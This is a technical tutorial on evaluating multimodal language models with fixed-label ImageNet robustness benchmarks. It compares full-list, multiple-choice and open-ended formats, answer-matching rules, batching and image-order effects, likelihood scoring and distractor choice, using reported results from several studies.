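# Adapting fixed-label image robustness benchmarks to evaluate multimodal language models

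## What the benchmarks measure and why text-generating models do not fit them

A fixed-label image benchmark is a set of images, each labeled with a class from a fixed list. The best known is ImageNet, whose validation set, which researchers use as the test set, has 50 photographs for each of 1,000 classes, with one label per photograph. The classes include brooms, volcanoes and about 120 breeds of dog. Given a photograph, a classifier returns one of the 1,000 class names. Robustness benchmarks such as ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch use ImageNet's class names with different images, so that researchers can measure how much accuracy a classifier loses on pictures unlike its training data.

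Multimodal language models such as GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL take images and text as input and generate text. They can also name what a picture shows, and researchers want to score them on the same benchmarks as image classifiers. But a classifier picks a label from a fixed list, while these models answer in free text. Researchers therefore have to turn the benchmark task into a question and convert the answer back into a label, and the score depends on how they do both.

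The usual score is top-1 accuracy: the share of images on which the system's single best guess equals the label. For a test set $S$ of images $x$ with labels $y$, and a classifier $f$,

$$\text{acc}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S} \mathbb{1}[f(x) = y].$$

There is no partial credit. If the label is "Norfolk terrier", then "Norwich terrier" and "candle" are equally wrong.

### The shift sets

A shift set is a labelled test set whose images differ systematically from those in the original benchmark. Six shift sets come up repeatedly.

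| Shift set | Origin of the images | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs from a repeat of ImageNet's own collection process | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| ImageNet-A | Unmodified photographs that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong | 7,500 | 200 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons, toys, origami and other renditions, mainly from Flickr | 30,000 | 200 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white results of Google searches for "sketch of" plus the class name | 50,000 | 1,000 |
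| ImageNet-C | ImageNet validation images under 15 types of synthetic corruption, at five severities | 50,000 per type and severity | 1,000 |
| ObjectNet | Crowd-sourced photographs with controlled background, rotation and viewpoint | about 50,000 | 313 |

Half of these sets do not cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which is easy to forget when a results table lists their scores side by side.

ImageNet-V2 has the mildest shift. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) copied the procedure behind the original validation set to make the new images as similar to the old ones as possible. They used Flickr images from a similar upload period and gave paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform the original labelling instructions. Accuracy still fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points across a wide range of models.

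*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, misclassifies them. The team downloaded photographs from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo and ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each. They discarded a photograph if either network got any crop right or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed this filter; after a further step to vary the kinds of error, people picked 80 by hand. As expected, ResNet-50 scores only 2.17% on the finished set, but DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, scores 2.16%, while the team puts human accuracy at about 90%. So the photographs are hard for convolutional networks in general. They may not be hard in the same way for a model with a very different architecture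 and far more training data, because the filter selected for one network's mistakes.

The original ImageNet annotators had instructions to collect only photographs, not paintings or drawings. ImageNet-R contains the kinds of images those instructions excluded. For *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) searched Flickr for them with queries such as "cartoon", "embroidery" and "tattoo", and had two rounds of human checkers clean up the results.

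ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R each use only 200 of ImageNet's classes, chosen so that any error would be glaring. The ImageNet-A paper gives the example that mistaking a Persian cat for a candle exposes a classifier more than confusing two similar terriers. The ImageNet-R paper adds that annotators would struggle to tell a drawn Norwich terrier from a drawn Norfolk terrier. Both benchmarks therefore have harder images than ImageNet but classes that are easier to tell apart.

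ImageNet-Sketch covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, searched for each class name, took 100 results and deleted the irrelevant ones by hand. If fewer than 50 images remained, they added flipped and rotated copies to fill the class, so the dataset's 50,000 images contain fewer than 50,000 distinct drawings.

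Papers report different sizes for ImageNet-C. *RobustART* (2021) describes 15 corruption types, grouped into noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts, each at five severities. Applying them all to 50,000 validation images produces 3.75 million images. *Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) gives a total of 750,000, which corresponds to a single severity. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) lists 19 corruptions and uses a random 100,000 images at each severity to keep the computation feasible. Anyone who pays a commercial provider per image will probably have to sample as well, and two "ImageNet-C" scores may then be based on different images.

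Unlike the makers of the other benchmarks, ObjectNet's makers controlled the shift when they took the photographs. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) lists object background, rotation and viewpoint as the controls. *Revisiting MLLMs* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), which used ObjectNet to test multimodal language models, gives the number of classes as 313.

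### The shift gap

The number that robustness researchers usually want is the shift gap, which is accuracy on the original images minus accuracy on the shift set:

$$\text{gap} = \text{acc}(S_{\text{original}}) - \text{acc}(S_{\text{shift}}).$$

In experiments by Recht and colleagues, the model that did best on the original images scored 82.9% on them and 72.2% on ImageNet-V2, a gap of 10.7 points. The gaps on ImageNet-R are much larger. ResNet-50 classifies 92.1% of ordinary photographs correctly and 36.1% of renditions, a gap of 56.0 points. Hendrycks and colleagues computed both accuracies over the same 200 classes, because a shorter list of classes makes the task easier whatever the images look like.

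A gap is not a pure measure of robustness, and ImageNet-V2 shows why. Recht and colleagues split the difference between the two test scores into three parts. One part is adaptivity: years of tuning on the original test set may have inflated the scores there. Another is a real difference between the two populations of images. The last is sampling error, which for 10,000 images comes to at most about one point either way at 95% confidence, far too little to explain a drop of 11. Adaptivity does not fit the data either. If models had merely learned the quirks of the old test set, newer models should have gained less on the new one. Instead the new accuracy follows a line,

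$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} \approx 1.11 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{original}} - 20.2\%,$$

so that each point of progress on the old images brought slightly more than a point on the new. That leaves the images. When the team kept only the easiest candidates from their pool, the original accuracies came back almost exactly. The choice among correctly labelled images was enough to make the gap appear or vanish. Engstrom and colleagues later re-weighted ImageNet-V2 to correct for biases in its construction and, as Hendrycks and colleagues report, arrived at a drop of only 3.6%.

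A multimodal language model's score also depends on how its text is converted to a label. If the matching rule rejects more correct answers about drawings than about photographs, the accuracy gap between the two image types widens even though the model recognises the drawings just as well.

### How a classifier produces a label

A supervised classifier, meaning one trained on images with ImageNet labels, ends in a layer that computes a score for each of the 1,000 classes, and it predicts the class with the highest score. To test such a model on a 200-class set, the evaluator ignores the other 800 scores and takes the highest of the remaining 200. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* applies this restriction to both ImageNet-R and the matching 200 classes of ordinary ImageNet.

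A contrastive classifier has no such layer, but it arrives at a label in much the same way. CLIP, from OpenAI, and its improved variant SigLIP each consist of an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and phrases into vectors in a shared space. Liu and colleagues describe the standard procedure. The evaluator writes each class name into a series of templates ("A sculpture of the …", "A bright photo of the …"), encodes the resulting phrases and averages them into one vector $t_c$ per class $c$. The image becomes a vector $v(x)$. The prediction is the class whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image vector:

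$$f(x) = \arg\max_{c \in C} \cos\big(v(x), t_c\big).$$

$C$ is the candidate set, the class names from which the answer must come. The evaluator can shorten or replace it without changing the model, and so can test the same CLIP model on 1,000, 313 or 200 classes.

In both cases, the system's answer is the highest-scoring entry on a list, so even a wrong answer is a valid label under the scoring rule. Given a picture of a seagull, which is not an ImageNet class, the system will return "albatross", "breakwater" or another ImageNet class.

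A multimodal language model also computes scores, but for tokens (words or pieces of words) rather than classes. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, adds one to the text and repeats. It therefore produces no list of 1,000 class scores from which an evaluator could take the highest or remove 800. Its answer may be a class name, a synonym, a broader or narrower term, or a whole sentence. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-VL answered "Brooklyn bridge" for an image whose labels include "suspension bridge". A human reader can see how the two might agree, but a string comparison would not match them.

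Evaluators can restore the missing step by allowing the model to generate only tokens that belong to names on the list, as Yuhui Zhang and colleagues did in 2024. Kisel and colleagues object that with 1,000 classes, this method runs 1,000 times slower than letting the model answer directly. It also requires control over the generation step, and outsiders can use many of the leading models only through a commercial interface that gives no access to the weights. Most evaluators therefore let the model generate text without this restriction.

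### One drawing, three questions

Suppose the image is a drawing of a Norfolk terrier. It would have to come from ImageNet-Sketch, since the class is missing from both 200-class sets. Suppose also that the model's answer, or as much as it can make out, is "a small brown dog". (The colour would be an invention, because the sketches are black and white. Generated text can contain such things.)

In the full-list format, which papers call the closed-world setting, the prompt lists all 1,000 class names (tench, goldfish and so on) and asks the model to reply with the one that best describes the main object. "A small brown dog" matches none of these names, so it is an out-of-list answer (usually called "out-of-prompt" in the literature). Under the strict rule that Kisel and colleagues describe, the evaluator lowercases the answer and the class names, finds no match and marks the answer wrong. They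 also propose a more lenient rule, which uses a text encoder to turn the answer into a vector and takes the nearest class name as the prediction. This always produces a label, but it may not be the right one, because many small dog breeds besides the Norfolk terrier lie near "a small brown dog".

In the multiple-choice format, the model sees the correct class alongside a few wrong ones, called distractors, and has to answer with a letter. If the options are "candle", "Norfolk terrier", "suspension bridge" and "accordion", a model that recognises only a small brown dog will pick the terrier and score full marks. If the distractors are three other small terriers, the same model has to guess. Whether partial recognition earns credit therefore depends on the distractors. If the model writes "a small brown dog" instead of a letter, a strict grader will find no valid option, and a careless one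 may read the opening "a" as option A.

In the open-ended format, or open-world setting, the prompt asks what the image shows without offering any classes. "A small brown dog" is a sensible reply, but its score depends entirely on answer matching, the rule that decides which class, if any, a generated answer counts as. A search for the words "Norfolk terrier" finds no match and marks the reply wrong. The nearest-name rule assigns it to a small breed, possibly the right one. Kisel and colleagues try to prevent this problem by including a few sample answers in the prompt to show how specific a reply should be.

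So the same degree of recognition can count as a failure, a lucky guess or a full success, depending on decisions unrelated to how well the model recognizes images. Direct comparisons of the formats come mostly from unshifted images. Kisel and colleagues ran all three formats, but on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Liu and colleagues used multiple choice with 26 options on ten datasets, including ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (Ramachandran, Garjani and colleagues, 2025) lists all possible classes in the prompt and covers the widest range of shifted images of the three studies, with ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and two sets of corruptions. The differences between formats plausibly carry over from photographs to sketches, but this is an inference.

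### The choices in order

An evaluator who converts one of these benchmarks must make six decisions, and the early ones constrain the later ones. For example, multiple-choice questions leave little to decide about how to match the model's answers to labels, whereas scoring open-ended questions depends almost entirely on the matching method.

1. Format: full list, multiple choice or open-ended.
2. Candidate set: all 1,000 ImageNet names, the 200 or 313 of the shift set, or a handful of options per image. The wording of the names belongs here too.
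3. Answer matching: exact comparison, a search for the class name inside the reply, or the nearest name in an embedding space, together with a rule for out-of-list answers.
4. Labels: ImageNet's single label per image, or newer annotations that accept several. This includes deciding whether a true but broader answer such as "dog" earns anything.
5. Gap calculation: which original images to subtract from, over which classes, and whether format and matching rule stay the same on both sides.
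6. Comparison: what a contrastive classifier has to do to count as having taken the same test. Liu and colleagues gave their CLIP-style models the same 26 candidates per image as the language models, which makes for an even contest but not for the 1,000-way test that CLIP scores on ImageNet normally refer to.

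## Putting the full list of classes in the prompt

Of the three formats, the full-list format is closest to a classifier's task, because the model must choose among all the classes at once. It also needs the longest prompt, since it includes every class name. Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* that most openly available models at the time had context limits of about 4,000 tokens, too few for the 1,000 ImageNet names. Most newer models can fit the list, but PaliGemma 2, a Google model that Kisel and colleagues included in their study, could not.

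### Writing the prompt and reading the reply

The class names need cleaning first. ImageNet took its classes from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and some of the names make poor options. "Sunglass" and "sunglasses" are separate classes whose photographs show the same thing, even though WordNet defines a sunglass as a lens for starting fires. One class is named "missile" and another "projectile, missile", which looks like two options in a comma-separated list. Kisel and colleagues used a hand-made set of names from their own earlier work, though they found flaws in that too. They also renamed "black-footed ferret" to "domestic ferret", because almost every picture in the class shows a domestic animal rather than the endangered wild species.

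The instruction can be short. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, sent GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout a prompt that opens with "You are an ImageNet classifier. Choose exactly one class label from the list". They also told the models to use no punctuation or additional words and to guess if uncertain, and they supplied the 1,000 names. Requiring a guess makes the test fairer, since a classifier cannot abstain either.

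A prompt should also state which object to name when a picture contains several. Lu and colleagues used images from IllusionBench, in which the layout of a scene, such as a forest or market, forms a hidden shape, such as a guitar. The paper's main text describes the models as explicitly prompted to spot the shape, but the instruction printed in its methods section asks only for an ImageNet class. GPT-4o named the hidden shape in 15.2% of the images, but a model that named the scenery instead had also followed that instruction. Some ImageNet-R images plausibly pose the same problem, for example a tattoo of a bird on somebody's arm.

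Kisel and colleagues told GPT-4o to return the class that best represents the main subject. Their prompt for the open models (Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and LLaVA-OneVision) omits that instruction and only requires a name from the list. So where GPT-4o beats the open models, some of its lead may come from clearer instructions.

The order of the names can also matter. Zhang and colleagues tested it on smaller datasets whose names fit into the prompt. On Caltech101, which has 101 object classes, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 70.5% with the names in the dataset's own order and 62.1% with the names shuffled. BLIP2-2.7B, another small model, fell from 53.8% to 22.3%. On Flowers102, a set of flower species, shuffling raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 6.1% to 10.2% and lowered BLIP2's from 28.0% to 14.2%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that prompt variation has a limited impact. That fits their tests of different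 wordings, which changed ImageNet accuracy by about 3 points, but it is hard to reconcile with BLIP2's 31-point drop on Caltech101. Both models are old, and the effect may be much smaller in current ones. An evaluator can avoid the problem by using the same order, or the same shuffling procedure, for the original images and the shift set.

Kisel and colleagues had the open models return a structured record with one numbered entry per image, and enforced a similar structure for GPT-4o through OpenAI's interface. This format makes replies easy for a program to read, but a model can still enter a class name that isn't on the list.

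Decoding settings determine how the model picks each token. At temperature 0 it takes the most probable token every time, and at higher temperatures it samples, so the same image can get different answers on different runs. Settings can easily differ between models in the same study. Lu and colleagues ran Llama 4 Scout without sampling, Gemini 2.0 Flash at its default temperature of 1.0, and GPT-4o at whatever defaults the interface applied. They allowed one reply per image and no retries. Temperature 0 does not guarantee repeatable results from a commercial model. Kisel and colleagues ran GPT-4o 31 times at temperature 0 on the same 625 images, and it averaged 74.69%, with a 95% interval of ±0.19 points. The open models they tested gave identical answers each time.

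The last step is to decide whether the reply names the right class. Kisel and colleagues' strict rule requires the exact class name. Zhang and colleagues accept any reply that contains the correct name, which allows extra words but would also count a list of several candidates as correct if it included the right one.

Evaluators usually try more than one prompt before choosing one. Ramachandran and colleagues tried several per model, then tested each model with the prompt that did best on a small validation set. This is reasonable, but if all the validation images are ordinary photographs, the chosen prompt may suit photographs better than sketches and so widen the shift gap a little.

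### Answers that are not on the list

Models given every class name in the prompt still reply with names that aren't on the list. Kisel and colleagues measured how often this happens on 31,250 ordinary ImageNet images, using all 50 validation images from each of 625 classes. They left out most wild animals, which non-experts label badly, but kept the dog breeds. Trained annotators had relabelled the images and could assign several classes to an image or none. The researchers tested five multimodal language models, four of which could take the full list, and ran supervised and contrastive classifiers on the same images.

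The table gives the out-of-list rate for those four models, along with their accuracy under the strict rule and after remapping. Remapping applies the nearest-name rule only to out-of-list answers. Accuracy means agreement with ImageNet's original labels.

| Model | Out-of-list answers | Strict accuracy | Accuracy after remapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 0.9% | 64.1% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o | 5.3% | 75.4% | 76.4% |
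| Qwen3-VL | 10.5% | 63.9% | 66.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 26.8% | 43.4% | 52.7% |

Kisel and colleagues used whichever text encoder worked best for each model. Remapping runs after the model has finished and costs very little.

Remapping raises GPT-4o's score by one point and LLaVA-OneVision's by more than nine. It also changes the ranking, since Qwen3-VL trails InternVL3.5 by a fraction of a point under the strict rule but leads it by more than two points after remapping. A strict score therefore depends on both recognizing the object and sticking to the list, and InternVL3.5 is very good at sticking to the list.

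According to the paper's supplement, remapping turns 44.5% of out-of-list answers into correct labels for LLaVA-OneVision, 38.8% for Qwen3-VL, 33.6% for GPT-4o and 30.6% for InternVL3.5. These figures are too high because they include images to which the annotators assigned no class, and Kisel and colleagues count any answer on such an image as correct. Without those images, the shares fall to about 40%, 32%, 23% and 21%, respectively. Most out-of-list answers therefore remain wrong after remapping, either because the model failed to recognise the object or because the nearest class name was the wrong one.

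The supplement also sorts the out-of-list answers by type. Depending on the model, 22% to 36% of them consist only of words from one of the listed names, as "keyboard" would for "computer keyboard". Another 3.2% of GPT-4o's out-of-list answers exactly match names in a different, widely used set of ImageNet names that OpenAI published, so they would have been on the list if the prompt had used that set. GPT-4o declined to answer in 6.4% of its out-of-list cases, which an instruction to guess might have prevented. The remaining answers, more than half for every model, are labeled "wrong", which means only that they fit none of the other types.

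Out-of-list answers are most common on images that have no valid ImageNet label. On these, GPT-4o's rate rises to 16.4%, Qwen3-VL's to 24.2% and LLaVA-OneVision's to 42.5%. InternVL3.5's rate also rises, from 0.9% to 2.5%. This is expected, because an accurate description of something that is not on the list will not be on the list either. Out-of-list answers can also occur when the valid label refers to a less prominent object. In an example from Kisel and colleagues, Qwen3-VL answered "camera lens" for a photograph labeled "lens cap", and ImageNet has no class for lenses.

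### What a rising out-of-list rate would do to the shift gap

All these rates come from ordinary photographs. They would probably be higher on some shift sets, because a model may describe the medium along with the object and answer "origami crane" or "pencil sketch of a violin". This is an inference, as are any conclusions drawn from it.

Let $r$ be the out-of-list rate on a set of images and $q$ the share of out-of-list answers that remapping turns into correct labels. The strict rule then costs the model $r \cdot q$ in accuracy, compared with the score after remapping. Subtracting the two accuracies gives

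$$\text{gap}_{\text{strict}} = \text{gap}_{\text{remapped}} + \big(r_{\text{shift}}\,q_{\text{shift}} - r_{\text{original}}\,q_{\text{original}}\big).$$

Suppose the share of out-of-list answers rises from 10% on photographs to 25% on sketches, and a third of those answers on each set can be remapped to the correct class. The accuracy gap between photographs and sketches is then 5 points wider under strict scoring than under remapping, purely because of how the model phrased its answers.

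However, $q$ may fall while $r$ rises. Kisel and colleagues provide rough evidence of this by separating single-label images whose original label the annotators confirmed from those whose label they replaced. The images with replaced labels are harder for every model. LLaVA-OneVision's out-of-list rate is higher on them (28.1% against 23.6%), but a much smaller share of its out-of-list answers is recoverable, so remapping adds only 6.2 points, compared with 10.4 on the confirmed images. GPT-4o's gain is larger on the harder images, at 1.2 points against 0.7. If sketches behaved like the harder group, the strict rule would slightly exaggerate GPT-4o's gap and understate LLaVA-OneVision's.

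Remapping can also go wrong on shifted images. If the model replies only "pencil sketch", the evaluator would record the nearest class name, perhaps "pencil sharpener", as its prediction. The safest course is to report the out-of-list rate and both accuracies for each set of images, so readers can see where a gap comes from.

### Class numbers, batches and folder order

Some settings that seem to be only for convenience change the score more than remapping does. One is whether the model replies with a class name or number. Numbers use fewer tokens and leave no doubt about spelling. Kisel and colleagues compared the two on 625 images, one per class, giving the models a numbered list ("0" for tench and so on) in the first case.

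| Model | Accuracy with class numbers | Accuracy with class names |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 7.7% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 48.0% | 64.2% |
| InternVL3.5 | 57.6% | 63.7% |
| GPT-4o | 70.2% | 74.2% |

When asked to answer with class numbers, three of the four models gave no out-of-list answers, but LLaVA-OneVision lost more than four fifths of its accuracy. This is probably because the model has to recognise the object and then find its number among 1,000 entries, and a mistake in the second step produces a valid but wrong label. Remapping can't correct these mistakes because the reply doesn't show which object the model recognised.

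Another setting is the number of images per request. The main reason to send many at once is to save money, because the evaluator pays for the class list with every request. Suppose the list takes 4,000 tokens. At the price Ramachandran and colleagues give for GPT-4o, $2.50 per million input tokens, sending the list separately with each of ImageNet-Sketch's 50,000 images would cost $500. With 100 images per request, it would cost $5.

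Whether batching harms accuracy depends on the model. In tests by Kisel and colleagues, GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL scored about the same with one, five or ten images per request, while LLaVA-OneVision dropped from 42.6% to 34.9% and then 27.2%. LLaVA-OneVision did especially badly on later images. Its accuracy on images in fifth place fell from 55.6% when they were sent alone to 27.0% in a batch of five, although each of these two figures is based on only 63 images. Batching had a smaller effect on Qwen3-VL, whose out-of-list answers rose from 28 to 61 out of 625 as the batches grew from one to ten. For the main experiments, Kisel and colleagues therefore sent ten images at a time to GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL and one at a time to LLaVA-OneVision. InternVL3.5 accepts only one image per request.

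Ramachandran and colleagues used batches of 100 images for consistency across models, which badly hurt the accuracy of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, which generate intermediate text before they answer. It scored 55.9% on ImageNet, 21 points behind GPT-4o. In a follow-up on 500 ImageNet images, its accuracy fell substantially as the batches grew, however much reasoning effort the team requested. Two larger reasoning models, o1 and o3, improved with bigger batches. Using the same batch size for every model therefore put o4-mini at a disadvantage, and part of its deficit reflects the batch size rather than its ability to recognize images. Its scores on the shift sets also come from batches of 100, but the follow-up does not show whether the loss of accuracy is as large on sketches as on photographs.

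The order of the images is the setting most likely to distort scores. Kisel and colleagues sent 6,250 images, ten per class, to GPT-4o in batches of ten. It scored 75.8% when classes were mixed at random and 86.0% when each batch contained a single class. Qwen3-VL's score rose from 63.5% to 77.0% with the same change. The models frequently gave every image in a single-class batch the same label, so recognizing one easy picture of a broom could lead them to label nine difficult ones correctly.

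The corrected labels support this explanation. In random order, GPT-4o agreed with the corrected labels more often than with the originals (80.8% against 75.8%), but in same-class batches it agreed with the corrected labels less often (84.6% against 86.0%). A model that copies one label across the batch will also apply it to pictures that the original annotators mislabelled, and those answers count as correct under the original labels.

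This error is easy to make. Datasets in the ImageNet style usually come with one folder per class, and a simple script reads the folders one after another. ImageNet-V2 has ten images per class, so a script that sends ten at a time would put exactly one class in each request. If the evaluator shuffled the original images but not ImageNet-V2, and the effect were as large there, GPT-4o would gain about 10 points on ImageNet-V2 only. That is nearly the whole 10.7-point gap that the best classifier showed in Recht and colleagues' experiments. Shuffling both sets before batching prevents the error, and sending one image per request removes the problem altogether.

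### Scoring each name by its likelihood

Zhang and colleagues restricted a model's answers to names on the list by calculating the probability of each class name as the answer and choosing the most probable one. This method works without putting the names in the prompt, so in 2024 it was a way to avoid the 4,000-token limit.

Let $x$ be the image, $q$ the question, and $w_1, \dots, w_n$ the tokens of class name $c$. "Guinea pig", for example, has two tokens. In the usual logarithmic form, there are two ways to score the name:

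$$s_{\text{sum}}(c) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}, x, q), \qquad s_{\text{avg}}(c) = \frac{s_{\text{sum}}(c)}{n}.$$

The sum of the token log-probabilities is the log-probability of the complete name. It penalizes long names, because every additional token multiplies the probability by a number below one. The average corrects for length but can favor long names too much, since their later tokens are often easy to predict from the earlier ones. For example, a model might give "weasel", a single token, a probability of 0.10, and give the three tokens of "black-footed ferret" probabilities of 0.05, 0.9 and 0.9. The complete name "black-footed ferret" then has a probability of about 0.04, so the sum ranks "weasel" higher. The average ranks "black-footed ferret" higher, because its geometric mean probability per token is 0.34.

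Zhang and colleagues tried both, and added a correction called classifier-free guidance. Some names are probable answers whatever the picture shows, simply because the words are common. Guidance compares the probability of the name with and without the image:

$$g(c) = t \cdot p(c \mid x, q) + (1 - t) \cdot p(c \mid q).$$

At $t = 1$ this is the ordinary score. When $t > 1$, the second term becomes negative and penalises names that the model would have favoured without the image. The evaluator has to choose $t$ and report it.

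The results on ImageNet were as follows.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | BLIP2-2.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Free-text answer | 22.8% | 25.3% |
| Likelihood, summed | 34.8% | 21.0% |
| Likelihood, averaged | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Likelihood, averaged, with guidance | 47.6% | 38.7% |

LLaVA-1.5's accuracy more than doubled without any change to the model. For BLIP2, likelihood scoring without guidance did worse than reading the model's answer, and switching between summing and averaging the likelihoods changed accuracy by 16 points. So the method removes out-of-list answers, but its results depend on how the scoring is done.

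For the free-text row, the models answered an open question because the full list did not fit in the prompt, and Zhang and colleagues searched each reply for the class name. On Caltech101, which allows a fairer comparison, LLaVA-1.5 scored 62.1% or 70.5% with the list in the prompt, depending on the order of the names, and 77.8% with summed likelihoods. Averaging the likelihoods instead gave 65.6%, and guidance raised that to 85.6%.

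The amount of computation grows with the number of images times the number of classes. An evaluator would have to score 50 million image-name pairs on ImageNet-Sketch and 6 million on ImageNet-R. Software can save part of this work by reusing the calculations for the image and the question across names. The method remains practical for a small open model and a 200-class robustness benchmark.

Even with guidance, LLaVA-1.5 scored 27 points lower on ImageNet than the version of CLIP it uses to process images, which scored 74.8% on its own. Zhang and colleagues traced most of the remaining difference to LLaVA-1.5's training data, which had too few examples linking pictures of the rarer classes to their names.

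## Multiple-choice questions and the choice of wrong options

Multiple-choice questions keep the prompt short and nearly eliminate answers outside the list. Kisel and colleagues report that with so few options, such answers don't occur in practice. Liu and colleagues chose this format after trying the alternatives. When they asked open questions, models tended to name common things, such as "person" for a photograph labeled "bikini". When they listed every ImageNet class, the prompt ran to more than 10,000 tokens, and the models that could accept a prompt that long often wrote long replies.

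The drawback is that the score now depends heavily on the wrong options, and the evaluator picks those.

### Building the questions

For each image, the evaluator takes the correct class name, adds distractors, shuffles the options and puts a letter in front of each. There are usually four options, but Liu and colleagues used 26, one for each letter of the alphabet.

The simplest way to choose distractors is to draw them at random from the class list. The evaluator can also take the names most similar to the correct one, take the classes that an image classifier confuses with it, or have a language model write the options. All distractors must be wrong answers, but about 38% of the images that Kisel and colleagues relabeled show objects from more than one ImageNet class. If a photograph labeled "espresso" shows the coffee in a mug, "coffee mug" is also correct. Kisel and colleagues therefore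 never used a class that their annotators had assigned to an image as a distractor for its original label. ImageNet-Sketch has only one label per image, so evaluators can't run this check on it without new annotation.

The options need shuffling because a model may choose one letter more often than the others. If the correct answer were always A, a model that always answers A would get full marks. A random order removes this advantage on average. To remove it exactly, the evaluator can rotate the options, asking each question as many times as there are options, moving every option along by one place each time, and averaging the results. A model that always answers A then scores 25% with four options. A stricter rule gives credit only if the model is right in every rotation. Both scoring rules require one request per option for each image, so rotating 26 options over 50,000 images would take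 1.3 million requests.

Kisel and colleagues instead repeated the test several times, with a new order and new random distractors each time. Their 95% intervals are at most about 0.3 points either way in the comparisons below, but they only measure how much the score varies between runs on the same 625 images. A different sample of 625 images could easily move a score of 90% by 2 points. The intervals are therefore good evidence that one kind of distractor is harder than another, but weaker evidence about accuracy on ImageNet as a whole.

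Both teams had the models reply with a letter rather than a class name. Choosing among four letters avoids the trouble that LLaVA-OneVision had with 1,000 class numbers, and the model scores 99.3% when the wrong options are chosen at random.

Liu and colleagues also varied the wording of the question. They had GPT-4o write ten equivalent templates for each dataset and picked one at random for each image, so that no single phrasing could affect every answer. When comparing models, it is best to save the finished questions and give every model the same ones.

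### Why random options inflate the score

Suppose a classifier gives each of $N$ classes a fixed score for an image, and $r$ of the $N-1$ wrong classes score higher than the true one. When the classifier chooses among all $N$ classes, it is wrong whenever $r$ is at least 1. When it chooses among the $K$ options of a multiple-choice question, it is wrong only if at least one of those $r$ classes is among the $K-1$ wrong options.

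There are $\binom{N-1}{K-1}$ ways to draw the distractors, and $\binom{N-1-r}{K-1}$ of them avoid all $r$ higher-scoring classes. If every draw is equally likely, the probability of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{\binom{N-1-r}{K-1}}{\binom{N-1}{K-1}}.$$

For $r = 1$ this simplifies to $1 - \frac{K-1}{N-1}$. With 1,000 classes, it is 0.997 for four options and 0.975 for 26. The table gives other values for 1,000 classes.

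| Wrong classes that outscore the true one | Full list | 26 options | 4 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.975 | 0.997 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.881 | 0.985 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.775 | 0.970 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.069 | 0.729 |

A classifier that ranks the true class only eleventh out of 1,000 will still answer 97% of four-option questions correctly.

Ties aside, the formula is exact for a model like CLIP, whose score for "tench" does not depend on the other names on the list. For a multimodal language model it is an approximation, because the options are part of the prompt and can change the answer. The model may choose a correct name that it would never have produced without the list, or reach an answer by eliminating the other three options. It may also favor a particular answer letter.

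The approximation seems to be a fair one. If only a few wrong classes outscore the true one, the error rate should grow almost in proportion to the number of distractors. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2-VL on ImageNet with different numbers of random options:

| Options | Accuracy | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| 16 | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| 26 | 97.4% | 2.6% |

Increasing the number of distractors from 3 to 25, about eightfold, raises the error rate about fivefold. The formula predicts this slightly slower than proportional growth when some images have many higher-scoring wrong classes, since a few distractors are already enough to cause errors on those images. On Food101, a dataset of 101 dishes, accuracy fell similarly, from 99.3% with four options to 96.2% with 26.

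### Distractors that resemble the right answer

Randomly chosen wrong options are easy to rule out because most ImageNet classes look nothing like each other. Liu and colleagues made the test harder by using BERT, a language model that turns text into vectors, to find the 25 class names closest in meaning to the correct one. Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell by 2.3 points, to 95.1%, and CLIP and SigLIP lost about as much when given the same options. Liu and colleagues call the decrease slight.

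Kisel and colleagues also tried BERT distractors, with four options per question, and added a method based on images. This method favored distractors that EVA-02, the most accurate supervised classifier in their study, tends to confuse with the correct class. They found these using EVA-02's confusion matrix, a table of how often a classifier mistakes each class for each of the others. The accuracies below are for the same 625 images and ImageNet's original labels.

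| Wrong options | LLaVA-OneVision | InternVL3.5 | Qwen3-VL | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 random | 99.3% | 99.6% | 99.3% | 99.6% |
| 3 from BERT | 88.6% | 92.7% | 93.1% | 95.9% |
| 3 from EVA-02's confusions | 79.9% | 83.7% | 85.8% | 90.7% |
| All 999 | 42.6% | 63.7% | 64.2% | 74.7% |

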